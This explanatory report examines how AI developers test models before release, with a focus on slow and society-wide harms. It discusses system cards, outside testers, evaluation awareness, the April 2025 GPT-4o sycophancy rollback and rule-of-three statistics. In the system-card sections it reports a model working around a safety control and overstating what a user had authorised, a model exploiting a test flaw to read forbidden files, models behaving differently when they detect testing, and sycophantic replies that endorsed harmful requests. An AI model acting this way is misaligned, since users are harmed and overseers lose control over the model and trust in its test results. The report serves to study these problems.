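# Testing AI systems before release for long-term and systemic risks

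## What testing before release is, and which risks are systemic or slow

Pre-deployment evaluation, or testing before release, means any test or study of an AI system before its release to users, done to decide whether to release it and in what form. It matters most for general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and which companies build into many products. Examples are the models behind the chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers test their own models, and some also let outside researchers and auditors test them. By mid-2026, eleven jurisdictions also had AI safety institutes or similar public bodies that test models, according to *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* (2026), an essay on the OECD's AI policy website.

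Testing before release rarely gives a plain yes or no. In 2025, for instance, several developers could not rule out through testing that their new models would help novices make biological weapons. They released the models anyway, with extra safeguards, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than a hundred experts (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

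Tests of this kind suit the narrow question of what a model can do on its own in a session of minutes or hours. But many of the harms people fear from AI build up over months of use, across millions of users, or among AI systems that interact with one another. It is far from clear that a test before release can find these harms.

### From trained model to release

A developer first collects and cleans a very large amount of text, images and other data. In pre-training, a computer program uses billions or trillions of examples from this data to adjust the model's weights, which are its internal numbers. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model that has broad knowledge but hasn't been trained to behave in any particular way. Post-training refines the base model with chosen examples and with rewards for good answers. Developers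 typically alternate between post-training and testing until they are satisfied with the results.

People usually use AI models as part of a system, which combines one or more models with an interface, content filters, web access and other tools. For example, GPT-5 is a model, and ChatGPT is a system that contains several models. This matters for testing because the same model can score quite differently with and without a web browser or memory.

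The developer's own staff may start using the system at this point. This internal deployment can come months before release, or without any release. Release means making the model available outside the company, and it takes two main forms. The company can run the model on its own machines and sell access, which lets it change the model or switch it off later. Or it can publish the weights for anyone to download, after which it cannot withdraw the downloaded copies. After release, developers gather feedback and issue updates, so the system in use a year later may differ a good deal from the one they tested.

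*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) argues for testing weaker, earlier models before a big training run, then testing the new model at intervals during the run, just before release, and again afterward. It adds that internal deployment may need its own test, since a model that helps engineers write code could insert subtle flaws into that code before any outsider has seen the model. This matters more now because leading companies have internal systems more capable than those they offer the public, and outsiders know little about how the companies use them.

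### Kinds of test

The simplest test is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a score. Benchmarks make it easy to repeat a test and compare models, but they become less useful over time. The questions may have been in a model's training data, or the model may use a shortcut to reach the right option in a multiple-choice test. Once all the leading models score near the top, the score no longer distinguishes them.

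A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, especially anything dangerous. Shevlane and colleagues listed nine dangerous abilities, including finding and exploiting software flaws, deceiving people, helping to acquire weapons, and breaking out of its computing environment to run copies of itself elsewhere. The tester tries to get the model's best performance by using tools, careful prompts and sometimes a version of the model without its trained refusals. Success is strong evidence that the model has an ability, but failure is only weak evidence that it lacks one, because the tester may not have found the way to bring it out. The *Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), an international agenda for AI safety research, concludes that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability.

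A propensity evaluation measures what a model tends to do when it has a choice, rather than what it is able to do. It typically tests whether the model resists shutdown, pursues goals that nobody gave it, or colludes with other AI systems. The results are only useful if the model behaves as it would outside the test, which is no longer a safe assumption. Some models can detect that they are being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness, and may act differently as a result. When the outside testing group Apollo Research examined Anthropic's Claude 4.6, the model's outputs mentioned being tested so often that Apollo did not consider its results reliable evidence of the model's alignment.

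In red-teaming, people or automated attackers try to make a system fail in any way they can. Unlike a benchmark, a red team can adapt to the system it is testing. What it finds depends heavily on who is on the team, how many rounds they get and which tools the model has, so a small team finding nothing in a week is weak evidence that the system is safe. One large competition in 2025 produced more than 60,000 successful attacks on the safeguards of 19 AI systems already in commercial use.

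Unlike these tests, which examine the AI, studies on people examine how using it affects them. In an uplift study, one group attempts a task with the model and another attempts it with, for example, only an internet search. The difference between their results measures the model's contribution. In one experiment that Bengio, Clare and colleagues cite, experienced programmers took 19% longer on complex coding tasks when they had AI help, although they believed it was speeding them up. Testing the model alone could not have revealed this slowdown. Field tests follow a system in its real setting. They are slower and more expensive than any test a developer can run on its own servers, and they need volunteers.

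### Two meanings of systemic risk

"Systemic risk" has two rather different established meanings in AI policy. Bengio, Clare and colleagues use it for risks that result from the widespread use of capable general-purpose AI across society and the economy. They discuss two of these risks at length, disruption of labour markets and loss of human autonomy. Autonomy here means people's capacity to form their own judgements and act on them.

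The European Union's AI Act also uses "systemic risk" as the name of a legal category, which this report calls EU systemic risk to keep the two apart. The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary guide to complying with the Act. The experts who led the drafting of the relevant part say, in a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, that the definition centers on risks specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model belongs in the category if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The table shows the four risks that the Code singles out, as listed in ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025).

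| | Systemic risk | EU systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Where the risk comes from | Widespread use across society and the economy | Capabilities at the level of the most advanced models |
| What makes it large | Many people and organisations change what they do | The harm itself is large in scale |
| Main examples | Labour-market disruption; loss of human autonomy | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; harmful manipulation |
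| An example that falls only here | A cheap, modest model spreads through offices and firms stop hiring junior clerks | One person uses a leading model to build a biological weapon |

The two examples in the last row show how much the meanings can differ. The weapon requires only one user and would be just as deadly if nobody else had adopted the model, while the loss of clerical jobs requires hundreds of thousands of users but no remarkable capability. The meanings can also overlap. The Code's broader list of risk types, as ALLAI describes it, includes risks to fundamental rights, societal well-being and democratic processes, and a leading model that swayed millions of voters would be a systemic risk in both senses.

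Tests before release fit the EU sense much better, because testers can probe a model's capabilities, while the effects of widespread use depend on who adopts the model, what they use it for, and how everyone else responds. Shevlane and colleagues left what they called structural risks out of their 2023 proposal for this reason. They wrote that testing a model sheds less light on such risks because "they depend so heavily on factors external to the model".

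### Three meanings of long-term

"Long-term" sometimes describes a long task. An agent, meaning an AI system that acts over many steps with tools and little supervision, may work through a whole software project. Researchers measure the length of such tasks by the time a skilled person would need to do them. At the end of 2025, the best agents succeeded about 80% of the time on half-hour software tasks, and the length of task they could complete at that rate had been doubling roughly every seven months. By late 2026, leading agents often finish jobs that would take a person a day or more. Because these lengths refer to human working time, a test on "day-long" tasks need not involve observing the agent for a day.

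The word can also refer to an effect that accumulates in users or institutions. Bengio, Clare and colleagues report a clinical study in which doctors' ability to find tumours without AI help had dropped by about 6% three months after AI help was introduced. This is one study, and they call research on the question nascent. The software may have worked as intended throughout, and even a perfect record of its outputs would not have shown the harm, because the change was in the doctors. Institutions can also change gradually, for instance when a firm stops training beginners for work that a model now does.

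The word can also mean that a risk changes after release. Users discover new applications and ways of prompting. The developer connects the model to more tools or trains it further, and other AI systems appear for it to interact with. Even if its weights stay the same, a model can become more capable when someone lets it use more computing power on each answer.

These meanings call for different evidence. A developer's report that an agent worked for thirty hours without a serious error is evidence about long tasks, but not about how months of daily use affect a person or how the same agent would behave with access to a bank account.

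### How a harm gets past a test

Suppose that a developer tests competently and in good faith. A harm can still escape, for any of four reasons.

A fault may be too rare for testing to catch. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of 100,000, a test of 1,000 conversations has about a 99% chance of missing the fault. A service with ten million conversations a day will produce it about 100 times a day.

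A risk may develop slowly. Emotional dependence on a chatbot takes repeated use to develop. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues describe a study in which signs of it appeared on a ChatGPT forum, where talk of attachment rose sharply nearly six months before the mainstream press reported the phenomenon.

A systemic risk may arise only from many users or systems together. When hospitals, banks and schools all build on the same model, one fault can disrupt all of them at once, even if each checked its own application and found the error rate tolerable.

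Conditions may also change after testing. When researchers trained language models further to sound warm, the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed about the same.

More effort before release helps with some of these risks more than others. Testers can find rare failures, at least in principle, by running more conversations and aiming them at the situations where failure is most likely. They can find slow harms only by testing for longer, and time is the resource a developer under competitive pressure has least of. For harms that arise among many users, a tester can simulate a population or a market of agents, but then has to trust that the simulation is accurate. Nobody can test a model in conditions that do not exist yet, so the best a developer can do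 is guess at likely changes beforehand and test again when they come.

### The evaluation gap

Results from tests before release also do not reliably predict how a system behaves in use, a problem called the evaluation gap. Benchmarks tend to overstate how useful a system will be. In one study, an agent wrote code that worked, but people still had to do considerable work on its documentation, formatting and quality before a real project could use it. Safety tests tend to understate how badly a system can behave, because the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on the worst behaviour possible.

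In a medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions, models with strong benchmark results still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers. Older safety-critical industries often require a system to meet a numerical reliability standard before it enters service. Bengio, Clare and colleagues find that computer scientists cannot yet give such robust, quantified assurances for AI. They also judge that reliable testing before release has become harder since early 2025, as more models can distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests.

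*A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* includes a common proposal, to test systems throughout their lives and not only at the start. This is sensible, and it would catch some of the problems that early tests miss because harms appear slowly or conditions change. It also means accepting that some of the evidence will come only after release, from the public.

### The evidence dilemma and Collingridge's older one

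AI capabilities change within months, while evidence about their effects on society takes much longer to gather. By the time a careful study of users is ready, the developer may well have replaced the model they used. Governments therefore face what Bengio, Clare and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. A government that acts early may entrench rules that turn out useless or harmful, while one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to harm. To inform this choice, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues recommend more openness from developers and structured methods for analysing harms that have not happened yet, like those engineers use in nuclear safety and flight control.

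David Collingridge, a British historian of science, described this difficulty for technology in general in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that early in a technology's life, society can still steer it but does not know enough about its harmful consequences to justify doing so. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, explains that the effects are hard to know early because a young technology is still changing, and its effects appear only as people deploy it, scale it up and integrate it into social and economic life. If that is right, some shortage of evidence before release is unavoidable, and better laboratory tests will only reduce it.

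Collingridge proposed remedies for his dilemma, but Genus and Stirling complain that later writers cite the dilemma and neglect the remedies. He wanted people to be able to correct their decisions later, so he recommended keeping several technical options open, avoiding dependence on any one of them, and preferring many small units to a few very large ones. He also thought that similar decisions in the past might provide the knowledge needed to avoid big mistakes. This makes the dilemma less severe for AI, since a company about to release a chatbot can study how earlier chatbots affected their users.

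General-purpose AI does badly on his other criteria. A few models now underlie applications in healthcare, finance and education, and repairing a fault after release disrupts everything built on them. A developer that publishes a model's weights loses most of its control over the model on the day of release, rather than gradually. A company that hosts its own model can correct mistakes more easily and widen access in stages, but users and businesses still come to rely on the model as it is.

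To interpret the claim that a model "passed its tests", a reader needs to know whether the testers measured a skill, a tendency or an effect on people. The reader also needs to know what unit they tested, because a single answer, a person who returns every evening, a group of trading agents and a national labour market can each go wrong while the others look fine. Other necessary details are how long the testers watched, who could have stopped the release, and whether that person or authority had to agree to it or only received a report. Finally, the reader needs to know what emerged once the system was in use that the tests had missed.

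## What developers test before releasing a leading model

With each leading model, the developer usually publishes a system card, a long report on how it tested the model and what it found. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on September 1, 2026, is more than 200 pages long. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Fable is open to everyone, and its safeguards block risky work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted people and organisations. Anthropic tests Mythos to learn what the model can do, and Fable to learn what an ordinary user will encounter. In November it released version 5.2 of both, with a system card structured in nearly the same way.

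### Seven families of tests

The September card groups Anthropic's tests into seven families. The last column gives the approximate number of pages on each.

| Family | What the testers want to know | Unit tested | Length of a run | Pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic-risk thresholds | Could the model help make chemical or biological weapons, or automate AI research? | Model with tools; people with the model; Anthropic's own research | One task, or a timed exercise for people | 31 |
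| Cyber | Can it find and exploit software flaws, and do the safeguards hold? | Model with tools; safeguards | One task | 14 |
| Safeguards and harmlessness | Does it refuse harmful requests, respond well to vulnerable users and avoid bias? | Model alone; model with the instructions it gets on Claude's website | One reply or one conversation | 18 |
| Agentic safety | Will it do malicious jobs, or obey hostile instructions hidden in web pages and files? | Model with tools | One task or one simulated campaign | 13 |
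| Alignment | Does it deceive people or overstep its authority? | Model with tools; model in use by staff | One simulated conversation or task; staff use before release | 49 |
| Model welfare | Does it have preferences or feelings that might matter morally? | Model alone | One interview | 27 |
| Capabilities | How well does it code, do science and handle office work? | Model with tools; teams of models | One task | 40 |

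The welfare of the model takes up 27 pages, compared with about four on the mental health of its users, which cover suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. Page counts are only a crude guide to effort.

A single task in testing can last a day or more. For version 5.2, Anthropic ran a 24-hour protein-design test, and its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a pre-release run in which the model formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, adds that the model worked on engineering problems "for days" in the company's testing. These tests involved long tasks, but not long periods of use by people.

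Tests for catastrophic risks matter most to the release decision. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic compares each model with thresholds it set in advance. A model with "CB-1" capabilities could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. A "CB-2" model could replace the rare experts needed to make a novel weapon. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as the model before it.

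Weaker results in other families of tests did not delay the release of Mythos 5.1. The model gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did. Anthropic also rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned behaviour as "low", up from "very low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity tests.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees that version 5.2 falls short of CB-2 but complains that nobody outside Anthropic can tell what score would have met that threshold. He thinks Anthropic gathers a great deal of data and then judges by feel. The criticism is fair even if the judgements have been good so far, because a threshold that only the developer can interpret is hard for anyone else to enforce.

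### Tests that involve people

Most of the seven families examine the model by itself or with tools, but the exercises on weapons-related science have people use the model to complete a task. In the exercise for Mythos 5.2, participants had 16 hours to work on one of two scenarios, one involving rare earths and the other bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. In the rare earths scenario, 14 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished in time without the model, as did 13 of the 16 in the bacteriophage scenario.

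Expert graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 days for the slightly older Claude Opus 5.5. But no report in any of these exercises has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, according to the passages Mowshowitz quotes. Anthropic concluded that the model is very good at literature review and computation but poor at recognising which ideas are new or which technical details matter.

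These figures are informative, but they rest on participants' and graders' estimates of how the work would have gone without the model. A comparison group would have given firmer evidence. Mowshowitz doubts that the method would reveal a dangerous jump in ability before it happened. The exercise measures how much a person can get done with the model in two working days, not whether people lose skills or become dependent over a longer period.

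Anthropic's staff also use the model for real work before release, while monitoring software looks for misbehaviour. With Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found rare cases in which the model worked around a safety control to finish a user's task, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These made up less than 0.01% of the monitored outputs, so a test of modest size would probably have missed them. Of the methods in the card, monitoring staff use is the closest to a field trial. However, employees of an AI company are an unusual group of users, and are unlikely to respond to a chatbot as a lonely fifteen-year-old might.

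Evaluation awareness also makes a clean result in the alignment tests less reassuring. In a LessWrong post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that Anthropic's automated judge found signs that this awareness shaped the model's choices in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. Cheema complains that the company offers little or no estimate of how this changes behaviour. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

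### Outside testers and the time they get

Anthropic ran most of the tests for Mythos 5.1 itself. The best-documented outside tester is METR, a non-profit that studies how well AI systems can carry out long tasks and speed up AI research. METR (2026) had access to the model for ten business days and ran a few tasks, including one that asked it to do open-ended research and write a report. METR's assessment relied more on what Anthropic supplied: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with an employee.

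For Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released three weeks later, METR again had ten business days and used five tasks. It asked whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic and did not assess alignment. For Mythos 5.2, METR dated its observations September 23, nearly seven weeks before the release, and based them on an early snapshot of the model. METR did this work unpaid. It drafted each summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final wording.

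Other outside teams ran narrower tests, attacking the cyber safeguards and trying to make the model obey hostile instructions in the material it was reading. One outside partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files it should not have accessed. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models by voluntary agreement, took part in testing version 5.2. Anthropic writes that outside testers' input contributes to its launch decisions, so the decision remains with the company.

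Ten business days is enough to run an agent through some hard tasks, but it would be too short for almost any study of users, even if METR had wanted to do one. METR got much deeper access for a separate study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It could freely share its main conclusions about risk from that study, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help competitors.

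People without such access can only study the documents. For example, Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from a Norwegian research centre, compares that card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It assesses how transparent and verifiable the reporting is, without testing the models.

### What the card measures about society

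The September card includes some tests on social questions. Anthropic checks whether the model treats political views even-handedly, whether it relies on stereotypes when answering questions, and how it handles elections. These tests all assess the model's answers. A model could pass them all and still change how millions of people get their political information, because they now ask it instead of reading a newspaper.

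One test comes closer to measuring an effect on a population by scoring how well the model can plan and run a covert influence campaign against simulated targets. To measure the model's full ability, Anthropic tested a version of Mythos 5.1 without the usual safety training. This version scored in the range that the company associates with its threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because scores on the test had bunched near the top and simulated people may not respond as real people do.

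Both reasons are good, but they applied before anyone saw the score, and a low score would presumably have been reassuring. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 again reported on an influence-campaign test. A version of Opus 5.5 with reduced safety training did slightly worse than Mythos 5.1 and better than Claude Opus 5. This ranks the models but doesn't show whether any of them could sway real voters.

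The card also covers AI's effects on a real institution, Anthropic itself. The company tracks how much its models speed up its research, because very rapid AI-driven progress is among the risks its policy covers. In the Opus 5.5 card, it reported that AI had not caused a sustained doubling of the pace of research. According to Mowshowitz, METR estimated in early November that the speed-up was about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as 3. He thinks Anthropic should have treated version 5.2 as crossing its threshold.

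Whoever is right, this measures how an organisation changes as its staff use AI. Anthropic can study this because it has access to its records, can interview its staff and has a strong reason to want the answer. A similar study of a hospital or a law firm would need the same kind of access, and probably a comparison with organisations that use AI less.

The closest developers come to testing for effects on the labour market is a set of benchmarks on professional work. On the Remote Labor Index, which is built from freelance projects, Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, against 17.9% for Fable 5.1, released ten weeks earlier. The rise suggests that the model can do more paid work, but whether employers then hire fewer people depends on prices, customers and managers, which the benchmark doesn't include. The September card's table of contents has no heading for employment, lost skills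 or emotional dependence.

Frequent releases make such effects hard to study, even for a willing developer. METR published its summaries of Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 on June 9, September 1 and November 9. A six-month study of people who began using Mythos 5 in June would still have been running when Mythos 5.2 came out.

### OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days after Fable 5.1. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a similar emphasis and puts cyber risk first. Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the "Critical" level on the company's scale of cyber capability, meaning that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. In response, OpenAI strengthened its protections, both for the public and for its own staff. It introduced alignment tests that can block a model from internal use,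 followed by an initial period of restricted internal use.

The card covers slow effects a little more fully than Anthropic's does. OpenAI tests how Astra responds to users under 18 in six categories, including emotional reliance, and Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in all six. OpenAI also trains the model not to present itself to teenagers as a substitute for real relationships. It tests conversations about self-harm and violence in which no single message reveals the danger, and has a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations.

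These are improvements on testing one message at a time, but they still measure whether the model's replies comply with OpenAI's rules. No teenager takes part, so the results cannot show whether a teenager who talks to Astra every night for a school term becomes more isolated, or whether the replies the model was trained to give prevent it.

These tests also can't show how common a problem will be. OpenAI builds them from unusually difficult cases, which is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but it warns readers not to treat the results as estimates of how often such behaviour occurs in normal use. The size of a systemic risk depends on that frequency. For a chatbot with a hundred million regular users, the same score on hard cases would be compatible with one in a thousand becoming dependent on it, which is 100,000 people, or one in a million, which is 100.

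OpenAI's card also shows how a system can change after testing. On September 29, less than four weeks after releasing Astra, OpenAI added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on the same model. A constantly available agent may affect its owner quite differently from a chatbot that the owner opens to ask a question. OpenAI also cautions that scores are generally not comparable with those from earlier cards, because it keeps changing its policies, graders and data. These changes help its tests keep up with its models but prevent a consistent record over several years.

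### How typical these gaps are

In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, divided what testing can cover into three layers. The capability layer concerns what a system produces, the human interaction layer what happens when people use it, and the systemic impact layer its effects on society, the economy and the environment. For misinformation, a tester could measure how often the model states falsehoods, whether readers believe them, and whether public trust in information declines.

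Each layer needs its own evidence. A more accurate model whose users have stopped checking its output may do more harm than an error-prone model whose users check everything. Weidinger and colleagues reviewed existing safety tests and found that the great majority belonged to the capability layer. They expected developers to do most of the testing at that layer, and application makers and public bodies to take more responsibility for the other two layers.

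Developers have added many tests since then, mostly at the capability layer. These cover agents that work for hours, realistic cyberattacks, AI research, and deception. At the human interaction layer, developers have added timed exercises with experts, as well as tests on mental health and emotional reliance that examine the model's replies but not the human. The only clear addition at the systemic layer in the two cards is Anthropic's measurement of its own research speed, which covers one very unusual company.

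In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined 186 reports that developers published with their models and 183 post-release evaluations for coverage of matters such as bias, privacy, environmental impact and the labour behind training data. They also interviewed developers. Developers' reporting was sparse and often superficial, and on bias and environmental impact it had declined over time. Academics, non-profits and other outsiders did broader and more rigorous work on bias, harmful content and unequal performance.

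Outsiders cannot fill every gap, because only the developer knows where its data came from, what its computing infrastructure consumed, and how it treated the workers who moderated content. Developers said in the interviews that such disclosures tend to get low priority unless they help sell the product or satisfy a regulator. The survey's idea of social impact is also narrower than systemic risk. Its "labour" category refers to the people who help make AI, so a developer could report on every category without studying anyone whose job AI had changed.

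For *Bench-2-CoP* (2025), Prandi, Suriani and colleagues collected about 195,000 questions from widely used benchmarks. They used a language model, whose judgements they had validated, to match each question to the capabilities and tendencies that the EU's Code of Practice lists as relevant to systemic risk. More than half of the relevant questions concerned the tendency to make things up, and none concerned self-replication, autonomous AI development or evading human oversight.

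Prandi and colleagues studied public benchmarks, but developers and specialists such as METR have built their own tests for the most dangerous abilities. This is why system cards devote many pages to autonomous research and evasion of oversight, even though public benchmarks underrepresent catastrophic risks. Developers' reports, in turn, underrepresent social risks. For catastrophic risks, the public has to rely heavily on tests that the developer designed, ran and described.

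### The case for putting severe misuse first

Developers have a serious reply to the complaint that they neglect slow and social harms. OpenAI gave perhaps the clearest version in April 2025, when it revised its Preparedness Framework, which governs its tests for catastrophic risks. The revised framework gives priority to risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what existing technology allows, and either instantaneous or irremediable. It no longer tracks persuasion, which OpenAI now handles through other policies.

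A biological attack could kill thousands of people, and no software update can undo it. Developers can test before release whether a model could help someone carry out such an attack. With slower harms, people have time to notice the problem and fix the model. Testing time is scarce, so developers should spend it where a mistake would be worst.

Tests for severe misuse have changed what developers release. They are why Fable has safeguards that Mythos lacks, and why OpenAI restricted its own employees' use of Astra. In the two cards, it is hard to find a similar effect from tests of bias or emotional reliance.

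But severe risks are harder to measure than the argument suggests. In June METR tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do. METR also drew on past trends and information from Anthropic to conclude that the model probably could not automate research projects lasting several weeks. By November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were reporting in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure. The biological exercises depend on expert opinion too. If informed judgement is good enough for those decisions, the lack of a precise measure is a weak reason to leave emotional dependence out of testing.

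Slow harms are also not always reversible. A developer can retrain a chatbot that flatters its users, but a firm that has stopped training beginners for five years cannot quickly produce experienced staff, and a suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot cannot be undone. Slow harms differ from attacks mainly because they leave time to intervene before most of the damage occurs.

Having time to correct slow harms after release helps only if someone is looking for them, so a developer that postpones studying them for this reason takes on an obligation to look. But much of the broader work on social impact that Reuel and colleagues found came from academics and non-profits, who generally cannot see the usage records where a slow harm would first appear.

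## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and the forecasting of rare failures

OpenAI does hold such records for ChatGPT, and in April 2025 they helped it recognise a fault that its formal tests had missed. An update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, had made it sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. One user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger pangs and dizziness, and ChatGPT wrote them, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

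### What changed in training

OpenAI updates the models in ChatGPT every few months. Its engineers usually test many small changes to post-training separately, then combine them in one model. Post-training includes reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to prompts, a set of reward signals scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals reflect qualities such as whether an answer is correct and safe, and whether users like it. The weight given to each signal shapes the model's personality.

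The April update changed how the model used feedback from users, memory of past conversations and newer data. It added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they seem to have weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). People sometimes give a thumbs-up to an answer because it agrees with them, so the new signal probably made the model more sycophantic. OpenAI also saw memory worsen the sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so in general.

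### The tests and the decision

Before the launch, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of prompts without live users. These evaluations covered maths, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, though OpenAI also checked answers to high-stakes questions about subjects such as suicide. It had tests for deception and made-up facts, but used them more to track progress than to block a release.

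OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving a small number of users the new version and comparing their reactions with those of people using the old one. It looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two answers people preferred, and how they used the product. Experienced staff also talked to the model, a practice OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks".

The offline results were generally good, and the people in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some of the expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were concerned about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results than to the testers' concerns and released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

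OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and it reached all users the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from user feedback and internal signals that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before every conversation, and this quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

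OpenAI then promised to treat personality, reliability, deception and made-up facts as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was indirect or a matter of judgement. It added tests for sycophancy to its release process and planned an optional "alpha" phase for volunteers, a modest form of staged release. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected users to notice little difference, but it promised to announce small updates in future and explain their known limitations.

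### Approval as a measure

Two things went wrong, and they need different remedies. The simpler failure is that OpenAI did not measure sycophancy. The company had discussed the risk of it in GPT-4o for some time, and its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave, explicitly discourages it. Some of its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model. But none of this work had produced a test that a new version had to pass. Such a test is fairly easy to write once someone decides it matters.

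The other failure is harder to fix. OpenAI used people's immediate approval as a stand-in for what was good for them over a longer period. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published the day after the withdrawal began, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A larger A/B test would not have helped, because people did like the answers and the test would only have measured more precisely how much. The test also shared a weakness with the training, since the thumbs-up ratings that had helped make the model more agreeable also served as evidence that it had improved.

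The experts' hunch proved right in this case, but one case cannot show how often such hunches are right. A company that acted on all of them would hold back some good updates. User ratings also matter, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong with an answer, and it is uncomfortable for a company to overrule its users because a few employees dislike the tone. For these reasons, "OpenAI should have trusted its experts" is too simple a conclusion.

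OpenAI's first remedy was to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. This is better than counting thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but satisfaction is only part of what is good for a person. Someone who has become emotionally dependent on a chatbot may be very satisfied with it for months.

The quick withdrawal also gives only limited reassurance about slower harms. OpenAI noticed the problem within days because flattery is visible in a single answer and irritated many users enough that they complained. If the update had slightly weakened people's judgement over six months, users might not have complained at all.

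Developers now test for sycophancy and report the results. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, released in August 2025, listed reduced sycophancy among the model's advances. Anthropic's 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5 reported that sycophancy had fallen markedly since Sonnet 4.6, but that "wet blanket" responses, which are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising, had become slightly more common. Measuring both faults is sensible because a developer could otherwise improve its sycophancy score by making the model unpleasant.

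Small updates get more attention too. In August 2026 OpenAI published safety results, including some on mental health, for an update to GPT-5.6 in ChatGPT. It ran the tests at the model's lowest reasoning settings because those account for the vast majority of use. These changes address only the first failure, since the tests still measure the model's answers and not their effect on people.

### What a clean test can rule out

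Sycophancy in the April update was common enough that almost any test for it would probably have found it. Faults too rare to show up in a test of ordinary size are a separate problem.

A short calculation shows how much a clean result can establish. Suppose that every conversation has the same chance *p* of showing the fault, and that conversations are independent of one another. The chance that one conversation goes well is 1 − *p*, so the chance that *n* of them all go well is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test, set this chance to 5%:

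(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *np* ≈ 3 and *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If *n* independent trials produce no failure, one can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the rate were higher, a set of *n* trials would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time. The true rate may be far lower, or zero. The table applies the rule to a service that handles a billion conversations a day.

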